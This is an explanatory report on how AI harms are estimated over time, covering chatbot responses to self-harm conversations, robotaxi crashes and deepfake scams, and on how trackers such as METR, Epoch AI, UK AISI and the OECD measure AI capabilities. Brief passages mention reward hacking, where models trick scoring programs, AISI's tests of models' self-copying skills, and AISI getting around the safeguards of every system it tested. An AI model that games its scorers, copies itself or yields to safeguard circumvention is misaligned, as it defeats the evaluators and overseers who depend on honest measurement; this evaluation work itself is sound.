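Harm grew by two thirds while exposure tripled, so the harm rate fell by about 44 percent. (The paper prints this calculation as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its result of 0.55 is about right.) The case counts as Mitigating because exposure rose and the harm rate fell.

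With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gave weights of 58.6 percent for Mitigating, 31.6 percent for Unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for Escalating. Before the cautious last step, the weights were about 82 percent for Mitigating, 14 percent for Escalating and 4 percent for Unclassifiable. Because the harm rate falls in 82 percent of draws and rises in 14 percent, the last step limits the four cells to a combined weight of about 68 percent, leaving nearly a third for Unclassifiable. The 58.6 percent for Mitigating is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer.

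### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on one of the calculation's many inputs, the assumed share of bad responses, which drops from 60 to 20 to 8 percent. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by this share, so the 0.15 percent cancels out when they divide harm by exposure again. User numbers affect the result only by giving some months more weight than others.

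Those percentages come from tests for which OpenAI deliberately chose examples that were likely to produce bad responses, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high, but this need not affect the trend. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the harm rate would still have fallen by 44 percent.

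A more serious concern is that the models may have improved less in real use than the three percentages imply. The drop from 20 to 8 percent is well supported, because OpenAI estimates that substandard responses in real traffic fell by 65 percent as it introduced the new safeguards. The earlier drop is more doubtful. Going from 60 to 8 percent is an 87 percent improvement over the older model, GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found that the updated GPT-5 gave only 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o.

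If 60 percent of responses were bad until the end of September 2025 and the share then fell by 52 percent, to about 29 percent, the estimated harm rate for 2025 would be about 0.49 instead of 0.33. It would still be lower than in 2024, but by less than a fifth, and the simulation would put much more weight on Unclassifiable.

The definitions also don't match exactly. OpenAI counts every response that does not fully comply with its standards, and these can presumably include responses that neither encourage self-harm nor fail to discourage it. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another in only 71 to 77 percent of cases. The conversations are also so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimate. OpenAI expects its methods to keep changing and warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. An analyst who repeats the calculation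 for 2026 with a new prevalence figure could therefore mistake an improvement in detection for a change in users' mental health.

The team's estimate no longer assumes that journalists cover a constant share of cases, but it does assume that 0.15 percent of users were at risk in every week of the two years. OpenAI published that figure only once, near the end of the period. If people increasingly turned to chatbots in a crisis, exposure more than tripled.

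The team also applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, an assumption that became harder to justify as ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80 to around 60 percent. Google had released no comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Many of the best-known deaths involve teenagers, but the overall result could still be Mitigating if Character.AI's responses got worse while ChatGPT's improved. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for companion platforms.

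The simulation does not capture these problems well. It draws harm and exposure independently, although an error in the user numbers would shift both in the same direction and leave the harm rate unchanged. In this respect, it overstates the uncertainty in that rate. But its uncertainty factors are rough judgments, and random draws cannot show that a test was unrepresentative.

### More harm under a reassuring label

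The team estimates that the number of conversations with a bad response rose by 1.6 million in a case labelled Mitigating. They acknowledge this and advise readers always to check the underlying estimates too. The label is useful to someone who wants to know whether safeguards are improving, but a crisis line deciding how many counsellors to hire needs the absolute number. Neither the label nor the number accounts for the people a chatbot helped, so they can't show whether chatbots do more good than harm in such conversations.

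Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. Based on the paper's inputs, the monthly number of bad responses rose to well over half a million in July, then fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. Chatbots had seven times as many users by December as in January 2024, but the assumed share of bad responses had fallen to between a seventh and an eighth of its earlier level. An annual comparison therefore shows harm rising by two thirds, but not the fall after July. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period. Monthly or quarterly comparisons would solve this, but few sources publish often enough to support them.

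### When the data are better, and when they are missing

The framework works best for self-driving cars. US law has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, which gives Tier 1 data on harm. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles, and the simulation assigned a 91 percent probability to Mitigating.

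The 2025 mileage is the least reliable figure, because the team extrapolated it from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and from two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using either share alone still gives a rate below the 2024 figure, between roughly 4.4 and 7.5. Changes in reporting are also unlikely to explain the drop. If the true rate had stayed constant, the share of crashes that companies report would have had to fall by 42 percent in a single year, even though they are legally required to report them.

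By contrast, the team found no usable estimate of harm for wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error, so the case is Unclassifiable. Documented cases number in the single digits per year. The only official search figures, about 60,000 searches in total, cover federal agencies, but state and local police conduct most such searches.

Cyberattacks and scams are difficult for a different reason, which is that they are deliberate. Attackers do not declare their attempts, and most failed attacks leave no public record, so nobody knows the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of the large financial organisations targeted by AI-enabled attacks suffered a data breach. In Verizon's yearly reports, the number of breaches fell from 117 to 50 among large financial organisations but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the financial sector. The organisations that contribute data to Verizon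 change from year to year, and the victim's size is unknown for most of the breaches. None of the sources recorded how far AI was involved. The team abstained on both harm and exposure.

The data on harm are somewhat better for investment scams that use fake video, images or voices. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and the losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI did not report this number for earlier years. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5 percent of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer organisation, and victims often cannot tell whether a video was fake. As for exposure, security companies report enormous increases in attempted deepfake fraud, but their figures do not cover the population in question.

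Mengesha and colleagues think attempts have probably grown faster than losses, which would make these scams Mitigating, and suggest that people may be learning to recognise them. But the harm rate could also fall because AI makes attempts easier. A scammer who used to call 100 people and fool two may now contact 10,000 and fool 50, which would cut the harm rate by three quarters but produce 25 times as many victims.

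## How are AI capabilities tracked over time?

Researchers can track capabilities by testing each new model, without waiting for complaints or press reports, but no single test stays useful for long. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, so it could not show the progress between them. WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, could not show the progress between OpenAI's o1 and o3, because both would probably get nearly everything right. Most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best models succeed at nearly everything on them.

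Joining scores from old and new benchmarks into one chart doesn't work either. A score of 30 percent on a new test may reflect far more ability than 90 percent on an old one, and ten points near the top of a scale may be harder to gain than ten in the middle. Even the same model's scores on the same test can differ depending on how someone ran it. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 had a claimed score of 65 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, measured an average of 55 percent over 16 runs.

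Researchers use two main statistical methods to track AI capabilities over time. One measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the other estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks from the scores of models tested on several of them.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tracks AI capabilities using the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

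METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals averaging about five years of experience and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.

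If an engineer gives up on a task after eight hours, METR doesn't count that attempt when estimating the task's length. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until this autumn, and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

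METR next runs the model six times on each task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task in minutes and p is the probability that the model completes it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how good the model is, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. At a probability of 50 percent the left side is zero, and at 80 percent it is about 1.39, so:

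50% time horizon = 2^(α / β)

80% time horizon = 2^((α − 1.39) / β)

Suppose a model attempts seven tasks, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Success rate | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 100% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 83% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 67% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 33% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 17% | 12% |
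| 16 hours | 0 | 0% | 5% |

These results are most likely when α = 6.80 and β = 0.984. The 50 percent horizon is therefore 2^6.91 minutes, or about two hours, and the 80 percent horizon is about 45 minutes. METR's actual fit is similar but gives less weight to large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the fit itself can't create an upward trend. But the fit does assume that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, they found that difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

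### What a two-hour horizon means

A model's two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't give it an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses GPT-5 for one two-hour job may therefore find it either reliable or useless.

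The two-hour figure is also based on how long a newcomer would take. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, so an engineer who knows the code well might finish equivalent work much sooner. A task must also be a single piece of work that can't easily be divided up, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task.

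METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automated tests. An online shop therefore couldn't infer from a two-hour horizon how well a model would handle an angry customer. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for handling refunds, but METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

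### The latest horizons

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally because the suite had few tasks that long. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

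On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks on this suite that take a person about a working week.

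Some of the jump from 12 hours to a week may not be progress, because the tasks changed too. METR had already enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of many older models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes in their horizons mostly to the different tasks and random noise. But a changed suite is very unlikely to explain the whole rise from four minutes.

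The November update also tests judgment, on which the models did less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a capability index, which means that it gives each model a single score fitted from its results on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

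score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Each model has its own ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb quickly from near zero to near 100 percent as models improve, because the questions are all about equally hard.

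METR's formula has nearly the same form as Epoch AI's, and both draw on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who answer different test questions. The main difference is that METR sets a task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes people. Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, so it can use benchmarks that no human has taken, but its scale has no natural unit.

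A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how the method compares models that never took the same test:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both slopes are 1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88 percent, which is σ(2), so its ability is 2. Model B scores only 27 percent on the hard benchmark, which is σ(−1), so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 above B's ability, or 3. Model C scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, which is σ(1), so its ability is 4. The method then predicts the two missing scores, 98 percent for Model C on the easy benchmark and about 5 percent for Model A on the hard one.

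The estimates for the hard benchmark and Model C depend on Model B's score. If a poor test setup had lowered that score from 27 to 12 percent, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 4 and Model C's estimated ability would be 5, although Model C had not changed. The estimates also depend on the assumed slopes. With Model B's original score and a slope of 2 for the hard benchmark, Model C's estimated ability would be only 3. Four scores are too few to check for either problem, so a real index needs many models tested on several of the same benchmarks.

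Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would fit the data equally well, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, as in the example.

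The published index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reported scores for 14. It applies these rules:

- A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks, and it must date from 2023 or later, because earlier data are too sparse.
- If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, only the highest counts.
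- Scores above zero that come from guessing don't count. On a test with four answer options, random guessing gives 25 percent, so a score of 40 percent becomes 20.
- Known errors in a benchmark lower the maximum score. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43 percent of its problems in the three easier tiers, so 57 percent was the most a model could get, and a score of 40 percent becomes 70.

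The two series agree fairly well, but this is not independent confirmation because METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts ability into a time horizon, and it accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's figures. It gives about four minutes for GPT-4, the same as METR, and about three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes.

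### Reading an index score

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, to 150 to make the scale easier to read. In *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The top-scoring models were therefore almost as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, a score of 169 does not mean that a model is 30 percent more capable than one scoring 130.

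Scores can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, both scores had risen by two or three points, presumably because new results had entered the fit. Readers comparing a score from September with one from December should therefore take both from the same edition of the index.

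A single overall score also doesn't show what each model is good at. On Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2025, when Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and Gemini models did better than predicted on one that involved images.

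By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave these two and four other models some of its staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. In the exercise's October round, which had 11 tasks, models did best on well-defined work such as coding and fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results.

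### The UK's Frontier AI Trends Report

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has evaluated more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. It published the first edition of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and this still appears to be the latest. The report combines results from several sets of tests, many of them private:

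| Series | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Success on tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | 5% (2023) | 60% |
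| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |

The experts in the last row, who had doctorates or equivalent experience, scored only 38 percent on these open-ended questions, so a model that did 60 percent better still got about four in ten wrong. In the self-copying tests, AISI found no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves unprompted.

AISI typically repeats each task ten times per model. Its charts show the best result so far as a line that rises in steps and can't fall, even if new models are worse than earlier ones. The line shows what the best available system could do, and a typical product may be well below it. For cyber tasks, AISI follows METR's method but uses experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take people instead of timing people, so an hour on AISI's chart may not equal an hour on METR's.

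The report also covers safeguards, which neither METR's time horizons nor the ECI measures. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get the newer one to comply with certain malicious requests. But AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

By May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was growing faster than in its earlier trend. It also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's separate cyber index gave a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The rough agreement is encouraging because the two organisations tested somewhat different models, though part of it could be luck.

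### The OECD's capability scales

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are based on expert judgment instead of a formula. The OECD worked with 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists to build nine scales for human abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and object manipulation. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as finding information with Google Search, and level 5 means that AI can match every aspect of the human ability.

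For each ability, experts choose the highest level at which the best AI systems perform robustly and reliably. They look at benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and use their own judgment where this evidence is missing. A robot that folds one kind of towel in a laboratory would presumably not raise the level for manipulation, because it might be unable to fold a shirt.

The scales have two advantages over test scores. They cover abilities for which there are few good tests, and the top of each scale stays fixed because human abilities change slowly. But each scale has only five levels, so a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next one. The experts' standards may also shift between rounds, and the OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with specialists.

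The published ratings are also out of date. The OECD completed them in November 2024 and released them as a beta version in June 2025, so they don't cover GPT-5 or later models. The OECD planned to update them in early 2026 and to survey experts every month, but no new ratings seem to have appeared. The OECD (2026) has mapped the scales to occupations to estimate how much of their work AI could do. The scales may be better suited to this analysis than to tracking monthly progress.

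### How the four trackers compare

| | METR time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | AISI trends report | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Nonprofit | Research group | UK government | Intergovernmental organisation |
| Domain | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with some judgment tasks since November 2026 | Whatever the 59 benchmarks cover, including mathematics, coding and computer use | Cyber, chemistry, biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society | Nine human abilities, including physical ones |
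| Frequency | Irregular, for selected models | Updated continuously | One edition so far, with separate updates on some topics | One set of ratings so far |
| Unreleased models | Sometimes tests them, but publishes horizons only for public models | No | Has priority access to leading models | No privileged access; experts use available evidence |
| Latest reading | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | 169 for the two leading models in October 2026; newer models led in November | Cyber tasks of over an hour (mid-2025) | Levels as of November 2024 |

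The ECI is the most convenient measure for checking whether this month's best model is better than last month's, because it covers many models and Epoch AI updates it often. The time horizon is easier to explain to a non-specialist but gives little information about performance on work outside its task suite. AISI's series are more useful for tracking the risk of hacking or biological weapons, but outsiders can't repeat the tests because AISI keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret.

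None of the four regularly shows the public what companies' unreleased models can do. UK AISI has priority access to leading models, but its trends report combines results and doesn't compare named models or developers. METR had access to non-public information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

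## How far can capability trends be trusted?

Capability trends can mislead, even though they don't depend on journalists or complaints. The test may run out of hard tasks or contain faulty ones, the scoring formula may distort the results, and a model that does well on the test may do worse at ordinary work. METR's time horizon is the best-studied example, because METR publishes its data and several outsiders have reanalysed it.

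### When the long tasks run out

In late 2025, METR estimated the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true value, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* (2025). In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which made the ranges for recent models much narrower. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours according to Cotra. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, compared with about eleven times for Opus 4.5 before METR added the long tasks.

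The range widened again because a task provides little information about a model that nearly always passes it or nearly always fails it. In METR's formula, the evidence that one run provides about the horizon is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time, 0.09 at 90 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent. One run on a task the model passes half the time therefore provides about as much evidence as 25 runs on a task it passes 99 percent of the time. Ho and colleagues point out that whole benchmarks saturate for the same reason.

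By early 2026, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in METR's suite, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). The suite had no task longer than 30 hours. METR could be fairly sure that Opus 4.6 managed five-hour tasks, but it could not rule out that the model managed 60-hour tasks too.

Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing what it can't do, which is harder once the model reaches the top of the available tests. Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out a dangerous level of research ability in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Outsiders may reasonably distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

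In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian reported that this was still the chart's most recent point as of October. METR had added no new points for about half a year, during which several major models came out.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. If two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that this would easily cost more than $1 million, not including task design. In 2024, many academics were shocked that the science benchmark GPQA had cost about $100,000.

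The human attempts also take time. At tenfold growth a year, models' horizon would rise from 40 hours to 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in one year. In the ten weeks a tester spent on one 400-hour task, the horizon would grow by more than half.

### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues resumed the series in November with the suite of longer tasks on which GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, the length of tasks that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier chart showed it doubling about every four months, so the trend continued at a similar or slightly faster pace after the gap.

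The models did poorly on the judgment tasks in the same update, which is a reason not to extend that trend to all work. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, connects these results to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thinks a fuller understanding requires much more work.

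A time horizon for coding could therefore keep doubling while judgment improves slowly. The new results can't yet show whether this is happening, because measuring a trend in judgment requires repeating the same tests on later models.

### Choices in the calculation

Even with enough tasks, a horizon depends on how METR analyses the results. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The program had penalised steep curves to keep them from following random noise too closely, a common technique called regularisation, but the penalty was too strong and made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80 percent horizons. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

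The mistake led METR to test how much other choices mattered. The table combines its results with one from ErnestScribbler:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50 percent horizons |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6 (about 7 hours instead of 12), usually within 5 to 10 percent for other models |
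| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25 to 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Count failed human attempts | 28 to 47 percent higher |

The result for public tasks could suggest that Opus 4.6 had seen them in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that most affected the result. Those were a handful of optimisation tasks, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 is generally strong. Still, it is striking that so few tasks could move the horizon by almost five hours.

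Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, just as the highest scorers on an exam were probably a little lucky. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise and extrapolating backwards, but it considers anything from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction in those horizons possible.

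Most of these changes leave the horizon within METR's published range, but that range is wide. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

The 80 percent horizon is even more sensitive to the choice of curve, and other reasonable curves can double it for recent models. METR (2026) had already warned in January that its two-parameter curve can't fit the top and the bottom of the data separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon even if it hasn't got worse at any task.

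### Why the doubling time is more reliable

ErnestScribbler varied the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But when all the human times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Even an error that affects only recent models has a limited effect, because horizons have grown so much. They grew from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings. If the latest horizon is 20 percent too high, the true number of doublings is about 7.2, and the doubling time is less than 4 percent longer than it seemed.

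The way METR assigned tasks could still bias the slope. If its best engineers did the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks are shorter than an average engineer's would be, and growth has been faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on who attempted each task, and has asked METR for it.

To drop METR's assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in its formula with a spline, a flexible curve that the data can bend:

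ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

Here f is the spline, which can never fall, and the other symbols mean the same as before. In a second model, they used item response theory to give each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, so tasks of equal length could differ in difficulty. It also accounts for how an AI model's repeated runs on a task tend to end the same way. If runs were independent, as METR's formula assumes, about 60 percent of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were.

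To compare the methods, they hid a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted each method to the rest, and checked its predictions for the hidden ones. Both new methods did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

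Their most surprising result is that the ability scores (α) from their second model, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. They match more closely than the same model's own time horizons do, and they don't need to be converted into human time. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where it is a poor guide to the length of task an AI model can complete.

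The relationship between task length and difficulty could also change above 30 hours, where the old data end. If 40-hour and 80-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement will make the horizon rise sharply, but if difficulty increases steeply with length, the horizon will seem to stall. The November reading is in this region, so its distance from earlier readings is less certain than the doubling time implies.

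Even a reliable past trend is not enough to predict future capabilities. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. The models fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Faulty questions

Some tests contain questions that no model can get right, because the official answer is wrong or the scoring program rejects good solutions. For example, even a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 57 percent on the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, because of faulty problems.

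A hidden ceiling like this makes progress appear to slow as models approach it, even if it has not. Suppose a model scores 40 percent and its successor 50 percent. The older model solved 70 percent of the solvable problems and the newer one 88 percent. On the scale that Epoch AI uses for its capability index, correcting for the errors makes the gain almost three times as large.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, had similar faults. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, but models had also seen some of the problems in training, which raises them. Nobody can simply correct for both, because exposure differs from model to model.

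METR's suite has had faulty tasks too. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, notes that METR removed some of them while adding longer tasks. If a fault makes a strong model fail a task that takes a person two minutes, METR's formula can fit the failure only by flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 50 percent line at a longer task. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the assumed performance was better than the real one. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

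### Has progress sped up?

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that horizons doubled every seven months. To convert a doubling time into yearly growth:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A doubling time of seven months gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, four months gives 8 times, and 3.6 months gives about 10 times. Over two years, the slowest of these rates produces about an elevenfold increase and the fastest about a hundredfold increase. Even a 10 percent error in the 3.6-month estimate, in either direction, could put the yearly factor anywhere from 8 to 13.

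Recent measurements fit the faster rate better. METR measured a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Growth by a factor of 3.3 would bring that to about 16 hours a year later, and growth by a factor of 10 would bring it to about 50. METR's November measurement was about a working week, though on different tasks. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

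But someone who looks for a faster stretch in a noisy series will usually find one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested whether a curve that speeds up can predict results it has not seen. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark

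Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line. For METR's series, acceleration therefore means that the doubling time itself has become shorter.

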